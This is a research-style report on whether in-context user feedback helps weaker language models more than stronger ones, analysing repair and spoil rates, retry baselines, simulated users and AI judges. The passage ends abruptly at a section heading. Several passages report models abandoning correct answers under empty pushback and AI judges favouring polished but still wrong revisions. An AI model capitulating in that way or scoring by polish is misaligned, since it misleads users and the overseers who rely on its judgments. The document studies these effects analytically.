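# Does human feedback during inference help weaker language models more than stronger ones?

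## What feedback during inference is, and what "helps more" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training to improve those predictions. Inference is the stage after training, when people use the model, as they do whenever they chat with a chatbot. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a US government commission's guide for Congress, defines inference as using a trained model to generate predictions and perform tasks on new data.

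Feedback during inference means the corrections, hints or instructions that someone gives a model while it works on a task, without changing its weights. The feedback is added to the conversation as text, which the model can use in its next attempt. A new conversation starts without it.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) gives a small example of feedback during inference. Language models translated everyday requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal notation in which engineers state how a machine must behave over time. One requirement was that a projector's blackout blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote a formula that only required the blind to be closed at some moment in that time. The system translated the formula back into English, the user saw the mismatch and replied that "being closed at one instant is not enough", and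 the model corrected the one wrong operator.

Human feedback is also used in training, which is easy to confuse with feedback during inference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the training version in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will like. Finally, they adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score well with the reward model. This changes the model for everyone who uses it later, and the people who gave their preferences never see those later users' tasks. The user who corrected the blind formula, by contrast, changed one answer, and the correction worked only because the model could read it and act on it. The ability to turn correct feedback into a better answer is called uptake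 here, and it varies greatly between models.

### From a bare verdict to a direct edit

In the blind example, a person can guide the model in several ways. The least informative reply is a verdict such as "wrong". A diagnosis identifies the fault, which here is that the formula covers one moment while the requirement covers the whole period. A proposed fix adds a remedy, such as requiring the blind to stay closed throughout. In a direct edit, the person changes the operator in the formula themselves.

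Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, turned most of this range into an experimental scale. They had a model plant one error in a good answer and then write three replies to it in the style of a hurried user. For an answer with cause and effect reversed, the sample replies are "Nope.", "I think you mixed up cause and effect." and "Other way around, X causes Y." Because the same model writes all three, the replies differ only in the information they give. *Feedback Friction* (2025) uses a different scale. The lowest level is the fixed message "The answer is wrong!" The next is a critique by the model that gave the wrong answer, and the highest is a critique by a more capable model. Both models are given the same material, including the correct answer, so these two levels differ only in who writes the feedback.

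How much information a verdict provides depends on the task. If a question has only two possible answers, "wrong" reveals the correct one, but for a long proof it gives almost no information about how to fix the mistake. Real users are often even vaguer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' categories of complaints in real conversations include just repeating the request and asking whether the model is sure.

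Direct edits need to be considered separately because the person makes the correction. If someone fixes a faulty answer by rewriting it, the result doesn't show whether the model can use feedback. An edit to an early step, such as a plan or the first lines of a program, is more informative because the model still has to continue from it.

### Who gives the feedback

Only experiments with real people can directly measure the effect of human guidance. But people are expensive, and they are inconsistent, which makes it hard to give every model the same help. Their advice can also be difficult for a machine to use. *Language and Experience* (2025) compared people and computer learners that played games with written advice from earlier players. The human messages included analogies ("orange is like terminator") and remarks about the writer's own confusion. The computer learners did better with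 advice written by a model, even when that model was working from records of human play. Experiments that use models as advisers may therefore overstate how much human guidance helps.

Many researchers replace the person with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part, so that every model under test can meet the same user with the same instructions. But simulated users don't behave quite like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users worked through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, which tended to give all the details at the start and rarely pushed back after a mistake. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing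 only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The same study found that, compared with participants in the United States, simulated users made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

Neither study establishes whether this distortion is larger for weak agents or strong ones, which is the point that matters most for this report's question. It could plausibly be larger for weak agents, because a user who supplies every detail unasked spares the agent from working out what to ask. Tests with simulated users can show whether a model is able to use clear, cooperative guidance, but not how often real people provide it.

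Feedback from a stronger model resembles feedback from a person who is better at the task than the model being helped, but only if the adviser really is better. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) compared feedback from another model with feedback based on whether the answer was correct. Model feedback worked slightly better on two easier benchmarks. On the harder OmniMath, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, GPT-5 reached 82.8% with correctness feedback and 74.5% with feedback from GPT-5 mini, which could solve 62.5% of the problems unaided. Like GPT-5 mini, people advising today's best models will often be worse at the task than the model they are helping.

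The remaining option is to give the adviser the answer key. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) argues that an adviser needs more information, but not more ability, to give good feedback on checkable problems. The adviser can be the same model as the one it helps. It sees the reference solution and is told to guide without revealing the answer; an automatic check flagged a leak in about 0.3% of cases. This setup fits a schoolteacher marking exercises, or a person who knows exactly what they want, but it fits poorly when the person is as unsure of the answer as the model is. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tests the exchange with and without the key and treats the versions with the key as an upper bound.

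Even without the answer key, their setup is more favorable than real use. A program checks each attempt, ends the exchange if the attempt is right, and calls on the adviser only if it is wrong. The adviser therefore cannot talk the model out of a correct answer, so the measured gain cannot fall below zero. A person without such a program can talk the model out of correct answers and lower its accuracy.

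### Two ways to measure a gain

Baseline strength is a model's success rate on the task without guidance, *b*. Headroom is the share of tasks the model fails without guidance, 1 − *b*, which is the most that guidance can add. If *g* is the success rate with guidance, absolute gain is *g* − *b*, in percentage points. Normalised gain is the absolute gain divided by the headroom, (*g* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

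The two measures can put the same pair of models in opposite order, as this invented example shows.

| | Without guidance | With guidance | Absolute gain | Headroom | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 60 points | 50% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 96% | 6 points | 10 points | 60% |

The weaker model gains five times as many points, but the stronger model has a larger share of its failures fixed. Ye and Yin's measurements show the same reversal. Their strong models rose from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%, a gain of roughly ten points that closed more than four-fifths of the gap to 100%. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 17.6% to 48.0%, which is three times as many points but only 37% of its gap. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they tried, had the most room to improve but did worst on both measures, rising only from 6.8% to 7.8%.

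Absolute gain is the better measure for deciding where to use an hour of a person's time, because it counts the extra tasks that get done. For studying how well models use feedback, normalised gain is better, since a model that starts at 90% cannot gain 30 points however well it uses feedback. When weak models "benefit more" in absolute terms, this is therefore partly because they have more room to improve.

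Normalised gain also has problems. It compares models on different sets of tasks. The stronger model's failures are usually the hardest tasks, so fixing 60% of them may be harder than fixing 60% of the weaker model's failures. Normalised gain is also unstable when a model already solves most tasks. If a model fails ten out of a hundred tasks without feedback, a single task changes its normalised gain by ten percentage points, and a net loss of five tasks gives a normalised gain of minus 50%.

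### Why trying again has to be part of the comparison

A second attempt can succeed for reasons unrelated to the feedback. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it the next time. Another attempt also lets the model use more computation.

Suppose the weaker model in the table gets two attempts at each task, with a checker that stops it at the first correct answer. If it has a 40% chance on every task at every attempt, two attempts without guidance succeed 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If instead it always solves the same 40 tasks in a hundred and never the others, two attempts still give 40%. Real models lie somewhere between. The content of the guidance may therefore account for all 30 points that this model gained with guidance on its second attempt, or for as few as 6. The stronger model's gain is even harder to interpret.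 Two unaided attempts could give it anywhere from 90% to 99%, so its 96% with guidance might be lower than its score would have been without guidance.

Calculation can't determine where a given model lies in that range, so a careful experiment includes a retry baseline, which is a comparison run with the same number of attempts and no feedback. When Ye and Yin replaced their corrections with an uninformative instruction to retry, most of the gain disappeared, which is good evidence that the content of the corrections mattered. But in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), two of the models did as well on puzzles with a plain retry as with any form of feedback.

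Retry baselines differ in whether the model sees its earlier answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), the model regenerates its answer from scratch, without seeing the faulty one. Cupiał and colleagues leave the earlier answer in place and ask for "a corrected solution". That wording implies that something was wrong, so their baseline is close to feedback that only tells the model it made a mistake. Subtracting it therefore probably understates what feedback as a whole contributes.

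### The hypothesis and its two rivals

The hypothesis is that human feedback during inference produces a larger absolute gain in weaker models than in stronger ones. One reason to expect this is that weaker models have more room to improve. Another is that a strong model can often find its own mistake when someone asks it to look again, so the person's correction adds nothing new. Consistent with the hypothesis, Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that the smaller of the two models they compare benefits more.

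A rival view is that stronger models use guidance better. Absolute gain is headroom times the share of failures that feedback fixes, minus the successes it spoils. If that share rises steeply with model strength, it can outweigh the shrinking headroom, and middling or strong models will gain the most. Klissarov and colleagues found that the ability to benefit from an adviser's comments grew with model size on four sets of hard reasoning problems. GPT-5 also pulled ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mathematics set where the two had started almost level, so a difference in headroom cannot explain the gap.

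The other rival view is that the model's strength matters less than whether the person knows something the model does not. Ye and Yin argue that a written requirement often leaves out part of what its author wants, and that no translator, however capable, can recover the missing part. In their tests the best models levelled off at about 89%, and a newer generation did no better until feedback supplied the missing intent. Such cases are common in everyday use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort complaints from real conversations, and it judged only 47.9% of them relevant to other people asking the same question. The rest concerned the particular user, such as someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan.

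*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a related theoretical result about a person who takes advice from an AI. The more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability that allows complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone.

These views can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If headroom matters most, the same adviser should add fewer points as models improve. If uptake matters most, the normalised gain should rise with model strength. If the adviser's private knowledge matters most, changing what the adviser knows should change the gain even when the model stays the same, and the adviser should still be able to help a better model.

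A model is "strong" or "weak" only relative to a task. In the tests by Cupiał and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% of programming problems at the first attempt but only 14% of a set of language puzzles. It started ahead of Gemma4-31B on the programming problems and far behind it on visual grid puzzles, so neither is the stronger model in general. Many of the models in these experiments are well behind the best of December 2026. A model that was strong in a 2025 study may be middling now, and tasks on which it had plenty of room to improve may leave a current model almost none. The older results are still useful evidence of how gains vary with baseline strength, but the size of the gain has to be measured again for each new model on tasks that it still fails.

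## The arithmetic of corrections: failures repaired and successes spoiled

If a model attempts the same tasks once without guidance and once with it, every task falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with guidance | Succeeds with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without guidance | A: still wrong | C: repaired |
| Succeeds without guidance | B: spoiled | D: still right |

Only C and B change the score. Each repaired task adds a success and each spoiled task removes one, so over N tasks the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, rewrite this difference in terms of three rates, and use it to decide whether a second model should interrupt an AI agent in the middle of a task. The failure rate without guidance, p = (A + C)/N, is the same quantity as headroom. The recovery rate, r = C/(A + C), is the share of failures that guidance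 repairs. The disruption rate, d = B/(B + D), is the share of successes that guidance spoils. Guidance therefore repairs N·p·r tasks and spoils N·(1 − p)·d, which gives

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The derivation does not depend on who gives the guidance, so the formula applies whether the guidance comes from a person or a second model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already derived an equivalent formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* for models that revise their own answers without outside help.

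Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is exact accounting, not an empirical model. It is necessarily correct for tasks with known counts for all four groups. Applying r and d to new tasks or another model makes it a prediction, which can be wrong.

### The break-even failure rate

Guidance helps on balance when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

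p > d/(r + d).

The same condition can be written as r/d > (1 − p)/p. The right-hand side is the number of successes per failure, which rises quickly as the success rate approaches 100%. As Reitich points out, it is 3 for a model that succeeds 75% of the time and 19 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. At 95%, guidance that spoils more than one right answer in 19 does net harm even if it repairs every failure. Landeg and Tambe (2026) report a more extreme case in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, with robot arms that back up and retry. On one set of tasks, a robot succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would have outweighed repairing all its failures.

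In this invented example, a person's guidance has r = 0.4 and d = 0.05, and two models each attempt 1,000 tasks. In the last row, the weak model has a much lower recovery rate.

| | Failures repaired | Successes spoiled | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, p = 0.7, r = 0.4 | 280 of 700 | 15 of 300 | +26.5 points |
| Strong model, p = 0.1, r = 0.4 | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | −0.5 points |
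| Weak model, p = 0.7, r = 0.05 | 35 of 700 | 15 of 300 | +2.0 points |

With r = 0.4 and d = 0.05, feedback breaks even at a failure rate of 11.1%. The strong model fails slightly less often than that, so feedback lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point. The repair and spoil rates are the same for both models, but the strong model has nine right answers that could be spoiled for every wrong one that could be repaired.

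The last row shows the main difficulty for the idea that weak models benefit most. The model has 70 points of headroom but gains only 2 points because its uptake is low. A model that already succeeds on 84% of tasks would gain slightly more, 2.2 points, if its recovery rate were 0.4.

Real measurements can resemble the invented ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models revise their own answers without any new information. Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on yes/no reading questions both repaired 35.0% of their failures. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, compared with 5.4% for the larger one. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller model had started with 17% of its answers right and the larger one with 89%. The tasks differ, so this isn't a fair comparison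 of the two models, but it shows how much the net change depends on initial accuracy.

Yang and colleagues compared models on the same grade-school mathematics benchmark. When they simply asked each question again, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled a smaller share of its right answers (3.2% against 8.3%), but it also repaired a smaller share of its wrong ones (23.9% against 44.9%). Even if it had repaired the same share of its wrong answers as Llama3-8B, GPT-4 Turbo would only have about broken even.

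Feedback that raises r can also raise d. Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that pressed Llama3-8B to look for errors. Averaged over three benchmarks, the recovery rate rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the disruption rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. At these averages, the break-even failure rate is about 24% for the neutral prompt and 40% for the pressing one. Telling a model to find its mistake is therefore reasonable only if the model is usually wrong.

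### Several rounds of guidance

People often correct a model more than once. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the formula repeatedly, assuming that r and d stay constant. The success rate then moves toward r/(r + d) from any starting point, and each round closes a fraction r + d of the remaining distance. The failure rate therefore settles at d/(r + d), the break-even rate.

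With r = 0.4 and d = 0.05, the resting point is 88.9% success. The weak model in the example would rise from 30% to 56.5%, then 71.1%, then 79.1%. The strong model would fall from 90% to 89.5%, then 89.2%. After enough rounds the two would have about the same success rate, and only the weak model would have improved.

The predicted curves closely fitted five rounds of unaided self-correction, but the study did not test external feedback. There is also reason to doubt that r stays constant when feedback is informative. If feedback spoils nothing and r never changes, success must eventually reach 100%. In *Feedback Friction*, models that received strong feedback on their wrong answers over several attempts levelled off below their target accuracy instead, probably because they repaired the easy failures first and the recovery rate on the rest was lower.

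### What normalised gain leaves out

Dividing the change in success rate by headroom gives

normalised gain = r − d·(1 − p)/p.

If guidance spoils nothing, as in the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, d is zero and normalised gain equals the recovery rate. Otherwise normalised gain is lower than the recovery rate, and the gap grows without limit as p approaches zero. If three models all have r = 0.4 and d = 0.05, normalised gain is 38% for one that fails 70% of tasks, −5% for one that fails 10%, and −455% for one that fails 1%. A low normalised gain in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that it uses feedback badly, unless the study also reports how many answers the feedback spoiled.

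Averaging separate ratios makes this worse. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026), which divides gains by headroom in tests of unlearning, warns that such an average can give great weight to cases that start near the ceiling. One of its models, Qwen3.5-9B, did worse in every configuration on gains measured from the starting point, but better on gains divided by headroom. It is safer to add up the gains and the failures first and then divide once.

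The term "recovery rate" can also mislead, because Landeg and Tambe use it for the net gain divided by the failure rate, which is normalised gain. Their smallest robot model succeeded on 61.0% of long tasks and gained 7.4 points, so its recovery rate was 19.0%. A method that repaired 19% of failures and spoiled no successes would produce that figure, but so would one that repaired 30% of failures and spoiled 7% of successes.

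### Three shapes of gain against baseline strength

How the gain changes as models get stronger depends mostly on how r changes. The next table keeps d at 0.05 and compares three invented patterns for r, all of which have r = 0.4 when the baseline success rate, *b* = 1 − p, is 50%.

| Baseline success | Gain if r is always 0.4 | Gain if r rises with strength (r = 0.8*b*) | Gain if remaining failures are harder (r = 0.8(1 − *b*)) |
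|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +35.5 | +6.7 | +64.3 |
| 30% | +26.5 | +15.3 | +37.7 |
| 50% | +17.5 | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| 70% | +8.5 | +13.3 | +3.7 |
| 90% | −0.5 | +2.7 | −3.7 |

If r is constant, the gain falls linearly as the baseline rises, losing r + d points for each point of baseline. Here that is 4.5 points for every ten, and the gain becomes negative when the baseline is near its maximum.

If the recovery rate r rises with strength, the line becomes a hump, and a mid-strength model can gain the most. The gain keeps growing only as long as r rises fast enough to make up for lost headroom. From a baseline of 20% to 30%, headroom shrinks from 80 points to 70, so r has to rise by about a seventh to compensate. From 80% to 90%, r has to double, which is impossible if it is already above one half. The absolute gain must shrink as models approach 100%, however well they use feedback, but how it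 changes at lower baselines is an open question.

If the failures that remain as models improve are harder to repair, headroom and r shrink together. The gain then falls quickly, which is the pattern most favorable to the hypothesis that weak models benefit most.

Ye and Yin's seven models, which translated requirements into formal logic, show the hump clearly.

| Model | Success without guidance | Absolute gain | Normalised gain |
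|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 30.4 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 30.8 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 17.6 | 95% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 11.6 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 10.6 | 93% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 10.2 | 93% |

The simulated user in this experiment accepts a formula that looks right, so it should spoil few correct ones, and normalised gain should be close to r. Normalised gain rises from almost nothing to more than nine-tenths. The gains over a retry baseline also shrink for the stronger models, from 26.5 points for the 3B model and 26.0 for the 7B to 10.0 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9.6 for Qwen3.8-Max.

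The best models' very high recovery rates may be partly due to the task. Of the 500 requirements, 43 left out information that the translator needed. These could account for most of the roughly 55 requirements that the best models failed. A single message from the user can supply the missing information, but a hard proof can't be fixed that easily.

On a task where even the best model has plenty of room to improve, the gains from feedback may not shrink for the strongest models. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B solved no puzzles even with feedback, while GPT-5-Thinking, the strongest model, improved the most and reached 68%.

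*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a roughly constant r. The researchers trained a small model to write hints for larger ones that answer questions about images. Across 17 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain was about 1.9 points smaller for every ten points of higher baseline score. Normalised gain showed no significant trend, and the recovery rate did not fall. The researchers conclude that gains shrink near the ceiling because fewer errors remain, not because hints work less well on them.

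The conclusion that recovery rate shows no trend with model strength seems right, but the rate varied a lot between benchmarks. The same three models recovered 46% to 62% of failures on one benchmark and 27% to 35% on another. If r had been constant at any of those values, the gain would have fallen by at least 2.7 points for every ten-point rise in baseline. The measured slope is flatter, which would fit a recovery rate that rises slightly with strength, although the upward trend in the data was not significant. The recovery rate could also be flat because stronger models use hints better but have harder failures left, and these effects offset each other.

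The disruption rate probably changes with strength as well. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models factual questions and then objected to the answers with remarks such as "Are you certain about that?" The ratio of spoiled to repaired answers fell from 5.0 in a model with half a billion weights to 0.7 in a model from the same family with 14 billion. If d falls relative to r, the strong end of every curve moves up, and strong models lose less than the table suggests. But the objections contained no information about the right answer, so the result reflects how well models resist empty pressure more than how well they use good advice.

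### What a study has to report

Success rates with and without guidance are not enough to tell these patterns apart. Reitich shows this with published results in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 answers right at first and 183 right after revising its own answers. GPT-4 may have repaired none of its nine failures and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, so its recovery rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

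Two methods with nearly equal final scores can also differ in how many answers they repair and spoil. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), models started with 124 right answers out of 200 and ended with 126 under one kind of feedback and 125 under another. The first kind repaired five answers and spoiled three, while the second repaired one and spoiled none. Someone who cares more about keeping right answers than about fixing wrong ones would prefer the second.

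A study needs to publish all four counts for each model, using the same tasks and success criterion. It also needs these counts for a retry baseline, because chance alone can repair or spoil answers. If a model has probability *q* of solving a task on any attempt, it goes from wrong to right with probability (1 − *q*)·*q*, and from right to wrong with probability *q*·(1 − *q*). These probabilities are equal, so on average chance leaves the score unchanged while making both r and d look larger than zero.

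Hou and colleagues ran their models a second time without hints to measure how often answers changed by chance. The second run repaired 6% to 16% of errors and spoiled 2% to 3% of right answers. With hints, the models repaired 46% to 62% of errors and spoiled 3.5% to 6.0% of right answers. Most of the repairs were therefore due to the hints, but chance could account for half or more of the answers that hints seemed to spoil.

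Even complete counts aren't enough to tell whether a difference in r comes from uptake or from the difficulty of each model's failures. Comparing recovery rates on tasks that both models fail without guidance can separate the two. If the strong model repairs more of these shared failures, its uptake is better. If both models repair about the same share of them, but the strong model repairs a smaller share of all its failures than the weak one does, then the weak model's extra failures were easier to fix. This comparison requires results for individual tasks, not just averages.

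The adviser has to stay the same as well. Reitich gave two models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% on its own to 67.4% with Mistral's solutions, which repaired 32 of Llama's 81 failures but spoiled 114 of its 419 successes. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% with Llama's solutions, which repaired 263 failures and spoiled only 10 successes. Llama's high baseline is only part of the reason for its loss, since the weaker adviser also spoiled a far larger share of right answers. Changing the model, the adviser or the tasks can change both the recovery rate and the disruption rate.

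For estimating the recovery rate r, the number of failures matters more than the number of tasks. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before letting a critic interrupt an agent, and in their own trial a pilot of 50 correctly predicted a gain. But the model in that trial failed about 90% of its tasks, whereas one that fails 10% would produce only about five failures in a pilot of 50. Even with ten failures, of which guidance repairs four, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 17% to 69%. Comparing strong models therefore requires either a very large set of tasks or one hard enough that they still fail often.

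## Revising the same answer with and without feedback

Models usually fail on different tasks, which makes their recovery rates hard to compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this by giving two models the same faulty answers to revise. The larger was Gemini 3 Flash, Google's commercial model, and the smaller was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Each model revised every answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. Both prompts contained the conversation and the faulty answer and asked for a better response.

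The revision without feedback is the retry baseline, so baseline strength here means the share of faults a model fixes in that revision.

### Planted errors and real complaints

In one test, Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in good answers to mathematics and coding questions. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed a crucial detail (such as the line that loads a code library), replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, or inverted a piece of logic (such as by writing "<" for ">"). It also wrote the users' replies. The main comparison used the most informative reply, which supplies the fix. An AI judge, given the fix, then checked whether each revision had resolved the error.

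The other test used complaints that real people had made to chatbots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out complaints that mattered only to the person who made them, so this test provides little evidence about feedback that supplies private knowledge.

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Absolute gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
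| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |

The small model gains more points in both tests, as the hypothesis predicts, but the large model has the higher normalised gain. On planted errors, the difference in normalised gain is too small to mean much. The paper also gives a second pair of figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%. That is a gain of 35.2 points, above the paper's overall reported range of 9 to 32, but the normalised gain is almost the same, at 61%.

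The difference is much larger on real complaints. Gemini 3 Flash does nearly as well as it did on planted errors, while Qwen3-8B's normalised gain falls from 62% to 36%. This is probably because real complaints are vaguer, so the model has to work out what the person wants before it can fix anything. A real faulty answer can also have several things wrong, whereas the planted errors were in otherwise good answers.

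The real-complaint figures are less reliable because agreement on the labels was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If labelling mistakes affect both kinds of revision equally, the true gain is larger than the measured one. But a judge that knows the complaint may give credit to a revision that responds to it without solving the problem, which would inflate the measured gain. I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

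Neither test reliably measures whether a revision introduces new errors. Human annotators checked samples of the revisions and reported that they couldn't rule out new errors elsewhere in the answer. The figures therefore show how often feedback gets a known fault fixed, which is a more favorable measure than how often it improves the answer as a whole.

### Where the small model's extra points come from

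Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried the less informative replies, on a smaller sample of about 100 questions for each kind of error.

| What the reply contains | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Almost half of Qwen3-8B's gain appears only when the reply supplies the fix, compared with under a third of Gemini 3 Flash's. A good part of the small model's advantage in points therefore comes from copying a correction the user has already worked out. When the reply only identified the problem, Gemini 3 Flash fixed about 47% of the errors it would otherwise have missed, compared with 33% for Qwen3-8B.

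A bare verdict helped both models on average, but not on every kind of error. For errors that reversed cause and effect, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate was lower with the verdict (79.6%) than without it (84.8%), though the sample is small enough that the difference could be chance.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in much more than strength. Gemini 3 Flash also had an unusual advantage because it had written both the errors and the feedback. In a preliminary run on about 400 planted errors, a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, fixed 48.5% without feedback, almost the same as Qwen3-8B, but only 54.7% with it. Feedback thus added 6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 32 for Qwen3-8B, so the baseline alone is a poor predictor of how much a model will gain.

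The small model's larger gain in points also depends on the large model having little left to fix. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used problems hard enough to leave every model plenty of room to improve, and told each model which items on a marking checklist its answer had missed. Over five attempts, the share of answers that met the whole checklist rose by 28.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 51.6 for GPT-5 and 79.7 for Claude Opus 4.1. Llama had started lowest, at 1.4%. Without feedback, none of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points.

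### An earlier study found much less benefit

A year earlier, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reached a more pessimistic conclusion about real complaints. It used conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people with free access to GPT models did everyday tasks. For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer from the original request alone and another that also took account of the faulty answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored both.

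In the fairer version of the test, where the reward model was given both the original request and the complaint, the answers that used the complaint won only 48% of comparisons on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. When the reward model was given only the request, they won 19% and 9%.

The study also checked whether the chatbots in the original conversations had improved their answers after the complaint. In LMSYS, where a small model called Vicuna-13B wrote most of the replies, the second answer beat the first 58% of the time, compared with 74% in WildChat, which used 2023 versions of GPT. If a revision that changes nothing useful wins about half the time, 58% is a poor result for a model that was just given a description of what was wrong. This supports the view that weak models often fail to use feedback, although the two collections also differ in their users and tasks.

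### AI judges often prefer the answer that is still wrong

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such pessimism comes from the scoring. To show this, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than either reviser, compare pairs of revisions without seeing the feedback. On planted errors, it rated Gemini 3 Flash's revision without feedback better in 37.8% of pairs and the one with feedback better in 27.2%; the rest were ties. Yet the revisions with feedback had fixed more errors.

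In the clearest cases, only the revision with feedback fixed the fault, so a good judge should choose it. The next table shows how often the judge chose that revision.

| Reviser | Planted errors | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% of 205 cases | 34.0% of 215 cases |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% of 574 cases | 54.0% of 274 cases |

On real complaints to be fixed by the large model, the judge chose the unrepaired answer in 62.8% of these cases.

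One explanation is that the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is likely to struggle with the same errors that the large reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, can't find without help, but can easily find many errors that Qwen3-8B misses. Consistent with this, accuracy on Qwen3-8B's planted-error cases fell from 80.8% to 67.6% when Qwen3-8B was also the judge.

Other work supports the idea that models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one of its datasets, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. A judge that relies on its own answers can't reward a model for correctly answering a question the judge gets wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average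 correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and a stronger correlation among the most accurate ones. Adding more judges of the same kind therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

The other explanation is that AI judges tend to reward polish. A model that revises without feedback isn't told what is wrong, so it makes more changes to tone and layout. With feedback, more of its changes are to content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred a formatted version of the same text in 73% to 97% of pairs, whereas two human readers preferred it 57% of the time on average.

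Polish must explain much of the judge's preference, because the judge can usually detect the planted errors. When it compared the original good answer with the corrupted copy, it chose the original in at least 96.6% of pairs for every kind of error. That task is easier, since the two texts differ only in the error. But another experiment also suggests that polish influences the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took revisions by Gemini 3 Flash that still contained the error and had the model revise them again, with or without feedback. The judge preferred the version without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time.

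The judge misses more of the stronger reviser's repairs, so a study that scores revisions this way will understate the benefit of feedback most for strong models. It could then find that weak models benefit more even if they don't. Checking each revision for the particular fault, as in the repair rates above, largely avoids this bias because the judge is told what to look for.

### How much of the conflict this explains

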